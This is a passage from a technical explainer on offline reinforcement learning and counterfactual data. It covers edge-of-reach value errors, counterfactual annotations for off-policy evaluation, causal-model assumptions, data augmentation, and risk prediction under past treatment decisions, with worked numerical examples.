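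The researchers then repeated the training but supplied the true values at edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4 percent of the states over the course of training, yet the agent learned successfully. This result is the most direct evidence for their explanation because they changed only the suspected cause. They couldn't run this test on D4RL, where the true values are unknown.

For D4RL, they checked the rewards instead. Without a penalty, the value estimates on Walker2d medium-expert rose above 10 billion, even with a learned model. The simulated rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones. With γ = 0.99, earning the same reward at every step forever is worth 100 times that reward, so an average of 3.96 corresponds to a value of about 400, while a value of 10 billion would require a reward of 100 million per step. On the two other datasets they checked, the simulated rewards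 were slightly below the true ones.

This rules out false rewards as the cause of the explosion. Wrong predictions of the next state can't explain it either, because no sequence of rewards below 10 is worth more than 1,000. Model errors could still have lowered the policy's real score in other ways.

A fixed error at the edge couldn't produce such numbers, because discounting shrinks it at every step back. But in a neural network, raising the value of one state can also raise the values of similar states. Suppose the network always gives cell 4 a value 2 percent higher than cell 3's, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each update towards cell 4 then multiplies the value of cell 3 by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098, and the value of cell 4 rises with it. After about 1,750 such updates, a value of 400 exceeds 10 billion, even with no reward.

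### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The minimum is over all the networks i, and π(s′) is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. The networks start from different random weights. Training brings their estimates together for the states it updates, so taking the minimum lowers the value only slightly there. Training doesn't update the states at the edge, so the networks' estimates for those states can still differ.

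Suppose three networks estimate the value of cell 4 as 12, 9 and 6. The lowest estimate gives a target of 5.4 for going right from cell 3, so the robot goes left towards the goal. That estimate is below cell 4's true value of 7.29, but the error does no harm in this corridor.

The method fails if every network overestimates the value of the same state. If each of ten networks independently had a 50% chance of doing so, all ten would do so only about once in 1,000 cases. But networks trained on the same data aren't independent, so RAVL adds a term that encourages them to differ. RAVL takes both this term and the minimum from EDAC, a method that uses no world model. In EDAC, the minimum penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. RAVL's rollouts already include the policy's own actions, so the penalty applies mainly to states where rollouts always stop. This allows the policy to move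 further from recorded behaviour.

In the simple environment, RAVL worked almost as well as supplying the true values. On D4RL with the true dynamics, it scored 107.2 on Hopper medium-expert and 101.2 on Walker2d medium, and its lowest score on the nine datasets was 76.4. The researchers retuned the strength of RAVL's diversity term for this test. MOBILE's penalty was zero, so changing its weight would have had no effect.

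The advantage disappears with learned models. Over 12 datasets, including three recorded from random policies, the published scores average 77.3 for RAVL, 80.0 for MOBILE, and 76.0 for EDAC, which uses no world model. RAVL did much better than EDAC on the medium and mixed Halfcheetah data but worse on several Hopper and Walker2d datasets. Its current scores are therefore a weaker reason to use it than its ability to keep working as world models improve.

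### Did uncertainty penalties work by accident?

The designers of the earlier methods added uncertainty penalties to counter model errors, but Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties worked mainly because they happened to lower the values of edge-of-reach states. World models tend to be more uncertain far from the data, where these states are also more common.

The true-dynamics experiment supports this, since removing the penalty along with all the model errors made the scores collapse. The direct comparison gives weaker support, because the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on Halfcheetah medium. Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

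According to the paper, world models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, so edge effects dominate there, but elsewhere edge effects and model errors may be mixed. In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's tests, for example, the learned models made large errors even over a single step on the tasks where MBPO failed. Sims and colleagues kept an uncertainty penalty when they tested RAVL on tasks with camera images, because it improved the results. The average score was 37.6, compared with 35.5 for an offline version of DreamerV2, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs.

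Success on D4RL's walking and running tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote ten methods in a common form and tested them on nine datasets. Three of the methods, including those from *MOPO* and *MOReL*, used a world model. On every dataset outside walking and running, these three ranked sixth or lower and did no better than simple imitation of the recorded actions.

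One experiment by Jackson and colleagues bears on this question, although it didn't test for edge-of-reach states. They kept MOPO's way of training and sampling the world model but replaced the part that learns the policy with one that stays closer to the recorded actions. The combination beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. Much of the older methods' weakness therefore seems to come from how they learn from simulated steps, and not only from the predictions. Jackson and colleagues also warn that researchers often choose settings by testing many policies in the real environment, so small differences between published scores, such as those of RAVL and MOBILE, may partly reflect how much tuning each method received.

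### Longer rollouts instead of lower values

Longer rollouts can also reduce the problem by moving the edge further from the recorded cells. If the corridor rollouts lasted three steps, the agent would update cell 4, and cell 5 would become edge-of-reach. An error in cell 5's value would be discounted once more before it affected a recorded cell.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, build on this. For a rollout of H steps, they show that the error in the starting value is at most

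δ_H + γ δ_(H−1) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ δ₁ + γᴴ ε

Here ε is the error in the value of the final state, and each δ is the error left after one of the H updates, numbered backward from the end of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, 95 percent of ε remains after 5 steps, 53 percent after 64 and less than 1 percent after 512. The formula compares the estimate with the policy's true value inside the model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which usually grow as rollouts get longer.

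The NEUBAY method uses 100 world models and no uncertainty penalty. It ends a rollout only when the models' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded step, so rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps. It also rescales signals inside each model to limit how far one prediction can move the state. Without this rescaling, the simulated states in one test diverged after about 10 steps.

Stopping rollouts earlier sharply reduced performance. The average score on the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets was 80.1 with the standard limit. It fell to 45.1 when rollouts ended at a level of disagreement that 1 percent of recorded steps exceed, and to 22.5 when 10 percent exceed it. In the runs that collapsed, the estimated values were far above the actual performance. Sims and colleagues describe the same pattern, which appears here with learned models and a different kind of agent.

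Penalties still helped in some cases, such as Hopper medium, where adding one raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. But on four tasks where a simulated ant navigates a maze, even a small penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. The researchers also tuned two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment.

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and simulates complete episodes, which last up to 1,000 steps on D4RL. Its model predicts several steps ahead directly from one state and a sequence of actions, so it uses its own predictions as input less often. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on D4RL and on NeoRL, a similar benchmark with narrower data. Other models got worse over full episodes because their errors accumulated.

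Lin and colleagues kept an uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues report that long rollouts helped most in their tests when the penalty was strong. With a weak penalty, very long rollouts could lower the score. Edge-of-reach states are unlikely to explain this, because an error at the end of a 1,000-step rollout has almost no effect on its start. Penalties therefore also seem to protect against real model errors, as their designers intended.

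But long rollouts don't always magnify errors. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found a large difference between a policy that follows a fixed sequence of actions and one that reacts to each simulated state. With a reacting policy, long rollouts could give better value estimates than a model-free method, and replacing bootstrapping with long rollouts made learning on a balancing task more robust.

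Lowering the value of untried actions can also make an agent miss better ones, as Ni and colleagues illustrate with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent always plays the first machine, however good the second one is. NEUBAY instead trains an agent on many guesses about the second machine, so it learns to try that machine briefly and then keep the better one. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if it is better.

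The clinic's records have a similar gap, so a strongly cautious method would keep the younger patients on treatment 1, where 37.5 percent recover, even though half would recover on treatment 0. But testing treatment 0 would mean giving them a treatment whose effect at their age is unknown, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

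## Counterfactual outcomes added to real data

Instead of trying treatment 0 on younger patients, the clinic could use doctors' judgments or a causal model to predict how those patients would have fared on it, and add the predictions to its records. Wrong predictions would distort any estimate that uses them, and even correct ones can do so if analysts count them in the same way as real records.

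### Judging a new policy from old records

Analysts often want such answers for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. A standard method, importance weighting, multiplies each recorded reward by

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

This weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action in that state, divided by the probability that the old policy would. Actions that the new policy is more likely to choose than the old one therefore count for more.

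Suppose a hospital randomly gave drug A to 80 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 20. Of these, 40 patients recovered on drug A and 15 on drug B. A new policy would give each drug to half the patients, so each drug A record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each drug B record gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted recoveries add up to 25 + 37.5 = 62.5, so the estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 62.5 percent, halfway between drug A's 50 percent and drug B's 75 percent.

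The estimate becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ. If the new policy always gave drug B, each of those 20 patients would count five times and the other 80 not at all. If the old policy had never given drug B, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. In a task with several steps, the weights multiply, so ten steps with a weight of 2.5 each give a single episode a weight of about 9,500. Weighting also can't correct for anything the records leave out, such as the patients' ages, which the clinic's physicians took into account.

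A counterfactual annotation is an estimate of the reward an action would have produced in a recorded case where nobody took it. Doctors, teachers or language models can supply these estimates without anyone trying a new policy.

### A true annotation that biases the estimate

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, give an example in which a correct annotation leads to a wrong estimate. A task has two equally likely states and two actions, up and down. The reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, whichever action the agent takes, so every policy has an expected reward of 1/2. The data contain one record from each state, both with the action up. An annotator correctly adds that going down in the first state would also have given a reward of 1.

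Now suppose an analyst adds this annotation as a third record and evaluates a policy that goes down in the first state and up in the second. In the enlarged data, half the records from the first state show each action. The real record there gets a weight of 0/0.5 = 0, the annotation gets 1/0.5 = 2, and the record from the second state gets 1. The estimate is

(0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3

Every reward in this calculation is correct, but two of the three records now come from the state with a reward of 1, so that state looks twice as common as the other. If the annotation had been for the second state instead, a policy that went down in that state would have scored only 1/3.

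Tang and Wiens avoid the problem by splitting each real record's weight between the record and any annotations attached to it. Suppose the real record and the annotation from the first state each get half. They contribute 0.5 × (0/0.5) × 1 = 0 and 0.5 × (1/0.5) × 1 = 1, so the first state's total is 1. The second state contributes 0. The average over the two original records is 1/2, which is the correct value. Any other split gives the same answer as long as neither share is zero.

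If every action has an annotation and all the shares are equal, the calculation for each record becomes very simple:

π_new(a | s) r + Σ π_new(b | s) g(b)

Here r is the real reward for the recorded action a, and g(b) is the annotated reward for each other action b. This is the definition of the new policy's expected reward in that state.

### Biased, noisy and missing annotations

In a task with many steps, an annotation has to cover everything that follows the action. A doctor would have to predict how a patient would do if given a different treatment now and the new policy's treatments from then on. Asking how the patient would do if usual care continued afterwards is more realistic, but the answer is biased if the new policy differs from usual care.

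Tang and Wiens tested both kinds of annotation on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 episodes each, using the best possible policy with some random actions mixed in, and then estimated the values of various other policies. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimates and the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the policies.

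| Annotations and how they were counted | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect, added as new episodes | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Perfect, sharing the weight of real records | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Assuming usual care, sharing weight | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Assuming usual care, corrected, sharing weight | 0.028 | 0.98 |

Adding perfect annotations as new episodes made the estimates almost useless for ranking policies. With shared weights, the annotations helped even when they were biased. To correct the bias, the researchers built a rough model from the records, used it to estimate the difference between usual care and the new policy, and subtracted that difference from each annotation.

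Random errors with a standard deviation of 1, half the full range of rewards, barely changed the results. Missing annotations mattered more, because a real record without one keeps its full weight, and uneven weights can make the estimate more variable. Accuracy improved steadily as more annotations became available. Filling the gaps with predictions from a model trained on the available annotations kept the results close to those from a complete set.

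The simulator supplied all these annotations, so the experiments don't show how well clinicians could provide them. Tang and Wiens recommend asking for annotations only after a policy has passed every check on existing records, because experts' time is expensive.

### Annotations written by language models

Language models can produce annotations much more cheaply. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used them on hospital records of patients who had received potassium or concentrated salt solution through a drip. They gave a model a patient's condition and a passage from a medical reference work, and asked what a blood test would have shown after a different dose. A fixed formula then turned the predicted result into a reward, which was 1 within the normal range and lower the further the result fell outside it.

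The researchers used the direct method of off-policy evaluation, which trains a model to predict rewards and averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would choose. They trained the model once on real records alone and once with the annotations added. To check the estimates, they split the patients into two groups, used one group's records as the data and treated the other group's care as the new policy. They used the second group's real outcomes as that policy's true value.

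Annotations helped more when the two groups' treatment differed more. Men and women received nearly identical treatment, so the error was already close to zero and annotations could reduce it only slightly. When the data came from patients on low doses and the policy being evaluated gave high doses, annotations reduced the error by up to 83 percent for potassium and 49 percent for sodium.

Adding more annotations largely stopped helping after about 700 for potassium and 500 for sodium, when all the doses had become about equally common in the combined data. Averaging the answers of two language models did no better than using the best one alone, and for potassium it did worse.

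Mandyam and colleagues checked individual predictions only for the doses patients actually received. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the five models they tested scored 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. The lower error for the high-dose groups suggests the predictions for other doses were also useful on average, but nobody can check them for individual patients.

### Keeping annotation errors out of the final estimate

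With the direct method, a consistent error in the annotations goes straight into the estimate. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, build on an earlier estimator, CANDOR, that uses annotations only to predict rewards and then corrects the predictions with real outcomes. For each record, the calculation is

r̂(s, π_new) + [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ] × [ r − r̂(s, a) ]

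The first term is the predicted reward under the new policy. The second is the real reward minus the prediction for the recorded action, multiplied by the importance weight.

Suppose the old policy gave each of two drugs to half the patients, and the new one would always give drug B. Drug B's true cure rate is 50 percent, but the annotations are based on a rate of 90 percent. A patient who received drug A has a weight of 0, so that record contributes the prediction, 0.9. A patient who received drug B has a weight of 2, and contributes 0.9 + 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.1 if cured and 0.9 + 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.9 if not. Half of the drug B patients are cured, so their records average 0.1. The average over all records is then 0.5, the true cure rate.

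The bad annotations still make the estimate less precise than correct ones would. In this example, the variance of a single record's contribution is 0.66 with the bad annotations and 0.50 with correct ones. Plain importance weighting, which uses no predictions, has a variance of 0.75, so even the bad annotations reduce the variance here.

But the correction requires real records of every action that the new policy might choose. In the clinic, no real outcome could correct a wrong annotation for a younger patient on treatment 0. The guarantee against bias therefore fails where there are no real records of an action, which is also where an annotation adds the most information. The method also requires the probability that the old policy would choose each action. Mandyam and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities, so they chose the direct method.

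Xiang and colleagues worked out when an annotation makes the final estimate more precise. They first considered a single action in a single situation, with n real records whose outcomes have variance σ². An annotator has a consistent bias of ε and answers with a variance of σ² + Δ. The first annotation does no harm if

ε² ≤ (1 − π_old) × [ (n + 1)σ²/n − Δ ]

where π_old is the probability that the old policy takes the action. Suppose π_old is 0.2, σ² is 1 and there are four real records. If the annotations vary as much as real outcomes, Δ is 0 and the rule allows a bias of up to 1. If they vary twice as much, Δ is 1 and it allows a bias of only 0.45. With 100 real records, the same noisy annotator could have a bias of no more than 0.09.

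What further annotations do also depends on the annotator's noise and bias:

| | Small bias | Large bias |
|---|---|---|
| Variance below twice that of real outcomes | Every annotation helps | The first ones help, but too many do harm |
| Variance above twice that of real outcomes | The first ones do harm, but a large batch can help | Annotations do harm |

A buyer might therefore give up too early on a noisy source with a small bias after trying a few annotations, or buy too many from a source with a large bias after seeing early gains. Xiang and colleagues developed an algorithm that divides a budget among several sources and situations at once. It reduced the mean squared error by about 21 percent in an invented clinical task and by 11 percent in a task based on 6.1 million records of students solving problems, where three language models supplied the annotations. Those were the reductions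 when each source's bias and noise were known. When the researchers estimated the bias and noise from 20 trial answers per case, the reductions were 19 and 8 percent.

### Two causal models that fit the same data

An annotation for a state and an action needs to be right only on average. A causal model can also calculate what would have happened in a single recorded case if the action had been different and the random factors had stayed the same. That calculation depends on assumptions that may be impossible to test by experiment.

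As an illustration, suppose a task has two actions, A and B, and each succeeds half the time. Luck is good or bad with equal probability, and A succeeds when it is good. Two causal models disagree about B:

| Luck | Action A | Action B, same luck | Action B, reversed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Bad | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Nobody can tell these models apart by running trials. Whichever model is true, A will succeed in half the attempts if tried many times, and so will B, and nobody can try both actions in the same attempt.

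Suppose an engineer has 100 records of A, with 50 successes and 50 failures. To learn from the failures, the engineer uses a causal model to calculate what would have happened with B in each one, and adds the results to the data. All the failures happened under bad luck, so the same-luck model adds 50 failures of B and the reversed-luck model adds 50 successes. A and B are equally good, but a policy trained on the first dataset would always choose A, because B never succeeds in it, and one trained on the second would always choose B, because B never fails in it.

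The harm comes from selecting cases by their outcome, so choosing the right causal model wouldn't prevent it. The choice of model, which can't be tested, determines the direction of the harm. If luck really is the same for both actions, each of the 50 added failures is correct, but together they cover B only in unlucky cases. Adding counterfactuals for the successes as well would give B a success rate of 50 percent under either model.

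The error does no harm here because the two actions are equally good. But suppose A succeeds in 60 percent of cases and B succeeds only in the other 40 percent. Adding counterfactuals for A's failures alone would again make B look perfect, although it is the worse choice.

The same problem affects the earlier answer for the clinic's patient, whose U was between 0.3 and 0.8. She had a 20 percent chance of recovering on treatment 0 because it worked for anyone with a U below 0.4. If it worked instead for patients with a U between 0.4 and 0.8, it would still cure 40 percent of all patients and none of the oldest fifth, as in the records, but her chance would be 80 percent. A trial that recorded ages could show which of these is true, but no trial could do so if U were something nobody could measure.

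### Choosing an assumption

Researchers call a counterfactual non-identifiable when several causal models fit all possible observations and experiments but give different answers. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that this also happens with more than two outcomes. In their example, an action leads to one of four outcomes, and a different action would have changed the probabilities:

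| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to model this is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give each outcome a section of that range. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the sections are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, that part of the range belongs to outcome 3, so the model implies that outcome 3 would have occurred. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the model implies outcome 4 instead. Both orders give the same probabilities for each action.

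Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules out such answers. Under this condition, an observed outcome i can change to outcome j only if the other action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2 and 0.83 for outcome 3, so outcome 2 cannot change to outcome 3. It can change to outcome 4, which has a factor of 2.5.

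The Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It draws a separate random number for each outcome from the Gumbel distribution, adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability, and picks the outcome with the highest total. To simulate a counterfactual outcome, it draws random numbers consistent with what happened, then keeps them fixed while it changes the probabilities. In the example, there is about a 77 percent chance that outcome 2 would still have occurred and about a 23 percent chance that outcome 4 would have replaced it.

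With only two outcomes, the condition implies an older assumption called monotonicity, under which an action that is better on average never turns a success into a failure. This rules out the reversed-luck model for actions A and B, but adding counterfactuals for failures alone is still unsafe. Under the Gumbel-max model, B always fails when A does, so B would look useless.

Oberst and Sontag present counterfactual stability as a plausible assumption that data cannot confirm. They intended the model for finding mistakes in a policy, and tested that use on an early version of the kind of sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens later used. They removed blood glucose and diabetes status from the records, learned a world model from 1,000 episodes, and trained a policy on it. The policy was much worse than the one that had produced the records, but importance weighting, ordinary simulation and counterfactual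 simulation all rated it as better.

Starting from real patients therefore did not correct the error in the world model, but it did help to locate it. In about 10 percent of the episodes, the model predicted that a patient who had died would probably have lived under the new policy. The researchers examined one of these cases and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Low glucose was rare and missing from the data, so the model had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops. Adding such imagined recoveries to the training data would have reinforced the error.

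### Replaying an episode with different actions

Counterfactual simulation can also train a policy. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) presents counterfactually guided policy search, which applies the three-step calculation from the clinic to whole recorded episodes. The method infers the noise, which is everything about an episode that the agent could not influence. It then replays the episode in simulation with different actions and uses the results to improve the policy.

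An ordinary world model has to generate new situations as well as predict what happens in them. Replaying recorded episodes removes the need to generate situations, which helps when an environment's rules are simple but its situations are hard to imitate.

Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is such an environment. The rules of movement are easy to learn, but only some arrangements of walls, boxes and targets can be solved. Buesing and colleagues used levels of ten by ten cells with three boxes, and hid each cell from the agent 90 percent of the time. The noise to be inferred was the starting level. A network that generated levels from scratch often produced unsolvable ones, but one that was first given a full recorded episode of 50 steps could reliably infer the real level.

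The researchers used both networks to estimate the values of three policies, from nearly perfect to nearly random. Estimates from invented levels had large errors, which fell as the network was given more of each recorded episode. Importance weighting failed, with relative errors above 80 percent, because the recorded actions were random and very different from those of the policies being evaluated.

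In training, the method produced better policies than learning from invented levels or inferring each level from the first observation alone. It also beat an agent that learned without a model from the same amount of real experience, but that comparison favours the method, which had the true rules of movement and reward. The inference network also had access to the true levels during its training.

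The method uses every recorded episode, successful or not, so it avoids the selection error in the example with actions A and B. Buesing and colleagues prove that if the causal model is correct, counterfactual outcomes averaged over all the recorded cases have the same distribution as the outcomes of actually taking the other actions. The choice between same and reversed luck doesn't arise in Sokoban either, because a move always has the same result in the same position, so the level and the moves fully determine the outcome.

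In other environments, the method may infer the noise wrongly. Buesing and colleagues warn that it may then attribute a failure to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, and overestimate what other actions would have achieved. For example, if a wall blocked the last target but the inferred level leaves that wall out, the failure looks like the result of poor moves, and different moves succeed in the replay. The policy then learns from a success that was impossible, as the robot in the maze did.

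### Recombining parts of real episodes

Another approach builds new records out of pieces of real ones. For example, a robot might have recordings of opening a microwave while a cabinet is open, and of moving a kettle while the cabinet is closed. A policy that imitates them may rely on the cabinet being open and fail to open the microwave when the cabinet is closed. Replacing the open cabinet in the microwave recordings with a closed one from the kettle recordings adds examples of opening the microwave with the cabinet closed, without predicting how anything moves.

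Pitis and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020 as counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA). CoDA estimates which parts of a scene affect one another at a given moment, then swaps independent parts between two recorded steps. Their later method, MoCoDA, recombines the starting situations and uses a learned model to predict what follows. This can cover more combinations but brings back the risk of prediction errors.

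Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the problem in a method called CAIAC. They assume that objects hardly ever affect one another, so the method only has to find out which objects the robot's action affects. For each object j, it calculates

C_j(s) = I(S′_j ; A | S = s)

This is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state, or how much knowing the action helps to predict where the object will be. It is zero for a cup out of the robot's reach. If the robot holds the cup and two equally likely actions would leave it in two clearly different places, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. CAIAC treats an object as unaffected if this value is below a chosen threshold. It then replaces the object's states before and after the step with those from another record in which the robot also did not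 affect the object.

The new record is valid if neither robot movement affected the swapped object, if the object doesn't interact with the rest of the scene, and if it would also have been unaffected in its new surroundings. The last condition can easily fail. A cube from another recording might lie in the path of the robot's arm, and the arm would go straight through it in the combined record. CAIAC doesn't check for this, because its measure of influence is unreliable in scenes unlike the recorded ones. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small share of the new records may be impossible.

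A validity test used the simulator's own dynamics to measure how likely the next state in each new record would be after the same action in the recombined scene. CAIAC's records were consistent with those dynamics, but CoDA's often were not, because its network misidentified which objects the robot affected.

They then trained robots on recordings of kitchen tasks and tested them with other objects in unfamiliar positions. The table gives success rates in percent.

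| Task | No added records | CoDA | CAIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 7 | 18 | 81 |
| Microwave | 1 | 7 | 75 |
| Burner | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Sliding cabinet | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Light switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CAIAC scored low because recombining recordings can put objects into new arrangements but can't produce a movement that nobody recorded. About 60 percent of the recordings began with the microwave, 30 percent with the kettle and 10 percent with the burner. None began with the sliding cabinet, the light or the hinged cabinet.

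Adding these records changes, by design, how often each situation appears in the data. This change would bias an estimate of a policy's average reward, as the added annotation did in the example by Tang and Wiens. It matters less when training a policy to choose an action in each situation, as long as the records are valid.

In another test, a robot had to push two blocks to target positions. With all 20,000 recorded episodes, CAIAC did about as well as training on the real records alone, because the real records already covered most arrangements of the blocks. With a fifth of the episodes, CAIAC did significantly better than training on the real records alone. CoDA's records lowered performance in both cases.

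## Outcomes that past decisions prevented

Complete and correct records can distort a model, just as invented outcomes can. If doctors, drivers or social workers prevented much of the harm, a model trained on what happened will underestimate the danger.

Suppose an illness kills 50 percent of frail patients without treatment and 10 percent with it, and doctors treat 90 percent of frail patients. It kills 20 percent of other patients without treatment, and doctors treat none of them.

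| Patients | Deaths if untreated | Deaths if treated | Share treated | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 50% | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Other | 20% | Unknown | 0% | 20% |

The death rate among frail patients is 14 percent because doctors treated 90 percent of them, of whom 10 percent died, and left 10 percent untreated, of whom 50 percent died. A model fitted to these records predicts a lower risk of death for frail patients than for the others. If the hospital then withholds treatment from anyone with a predicted risk below 15 percent, the death rate among frail patients rises from 14 to 50 percent. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because 14 percent is the correct death rate under the doctors' past decisions.

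Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a similar case from a Pittsburgh study. A model meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit predicted a lower risk of death for those with a history of asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than pneumonia patients overall. A hospital that admitted only the patients the model rated high-risk would have sent them home.

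### Risk with and without treatment

Predicting risk under past treatment is still useful for some purposes. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, studied 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on hemodialysis, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 43 percent if transplants were as available as they had been at the time. Without any transplants, it was 59 to 62 percent, depending on the estimation method. A patient who wants to know what to expect needs the 43 percent estimate, while a doctor weighing up the value of a transplant also needs to know the risk without one.

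Model developers often don't make clear which risk they mean. Van Geloven and colleagues report that, for five of 16 earlier models of time to death on dialysis, the developers did not explain how they had handled transplants.

The difference can affect who gets treated. British guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10 percent according to a model called QRISK. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021) points out that this decision requires knowing a person's risk without treatment. The developers of QRISK3 left out people who already took statins but ignored statins that people started later, so the model may estimate a risk below 10 percent for someone whose untreated risk is 11 percent.

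The alternative target is the risk under a specified decision, such as P(death | patient, do(no treatment)). In the example, this is 50 percent for frail patients and 20 percent for the others, so the frail come first. The simplest way to estimate it is to train a model only on patients who went untreated, which requires three assumptions:

- **Measured confounders.** The records include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors left only the strongest frail patients untreated, and nobody recorded strength, the deaths among those patients would understate the risk for the rest.
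- **Overlap.** Some patients of every kind went untreated. This is the requirement of support, applied to the decision in question.
- **A well-defined treatment.** Going untreated in the records means the same as going untreated under the new policy. This fails if, for example, people take fewer risks once they know that no treatment is available.

Records can reveal a lack of overlap, but they can't show that a confounder is missing.

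### Calls to a child welfare hotline

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the models predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. Because an investigation can make another report less likely, the researchers compared an ordinary model, trained on all calls, with a counterfactual model, trained only on calls that staff had not investigated.

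Which model looked better depended on the test. The ordinary model looked better when measured against the recorded outcomes, because those outcomes included the effects of investigations. The two models looked equally good on uninvestigated calls alone, but those calls were not typical of all calls. For their own test, the researchers predicted what would have happened without an investigation for every call, then used importance weighting to correct the predictions with real outcomes from uninvestigated calls. On this test, the counterfactual model was better and the ordinary model underestimated risk.

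That test also relies on estimated outcomes, so Coston and colleagues checked it on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. Treatment cut each case's risk by 90 percent. Bad outcomes occurred in 17 percent of the recorded cases but would have occurred in 40 percent without treatment. The ordinary model again scored better on the recorded outcomes, although the counterfactual model was actually better, and the corrected test came closest to the models' true performance.

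They also checked the models against social workers' later decisions. If each model flagged half of all calls, about the share that staff investigated, the ordinary model would miss nearly half the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, and the counterfactual model would miss 27 percent. The ordinary model scored 0.48 at ranking investigated cases that led to such a placement above those that didn't, and the counterfactual model scored 0.62. Guessing would score 0.5. This evidence doesn't depend on estimated outcomes, but it assumes that social workers were good at recognising the children in most danger.

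The recorded outcomes also made the counterfactual model seem miscalibrated by race, because staff investigated Black families more often and those investigations lowered the families' recorded rate of new reports. In the corrected test, the model's predicted risks were about right for both racial groups.

### Confounders that a model can't use

Sometimes the records contain every confounder, but the finished model can't use them all. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) give several reasons in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*: the hotline's software couldn't analyse a call in progress, the law or ethics may rule out race as an input, and an agency may want a model simple enough to explain. Developers commonly leave such factors out of training too, which can bias the predictions.

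Suppose half of the frail patients have a weak heart. Without treatment, 80 percent of these patients and 20 percent of the other frail patients would die, for an average of 50 percent. Doctors leave only 2 percent of those with a weak heart untreated, but 18 percent of the rest. One in ten untreated frail patients then has a weak heart, and the death rate among all untreated frail patients is 26 percent. A model that includes frailty but not heart condition would estimate the death rate without treatment at 26 percent instead of 50.

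The remedy has two stages. A first model, trained on untreated patients, uses both frailty and heart condition to predict the untreated risk for all patients, including treated ones. A second model, which uses frailty alone, is then trained on these predictions and gives the correct 50 percent. A more robust version also corrects the first model's predictions with real outcomes before the second stage.

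The researchers used the hotline data to predict whether the agency would offer a family services if it investigated. They used race and the allegations made in the call only in the first stage. The mean squared error was 0.290 for the standard method, 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the corrected version. In some simulations with little confounding, however, the standard method did best.

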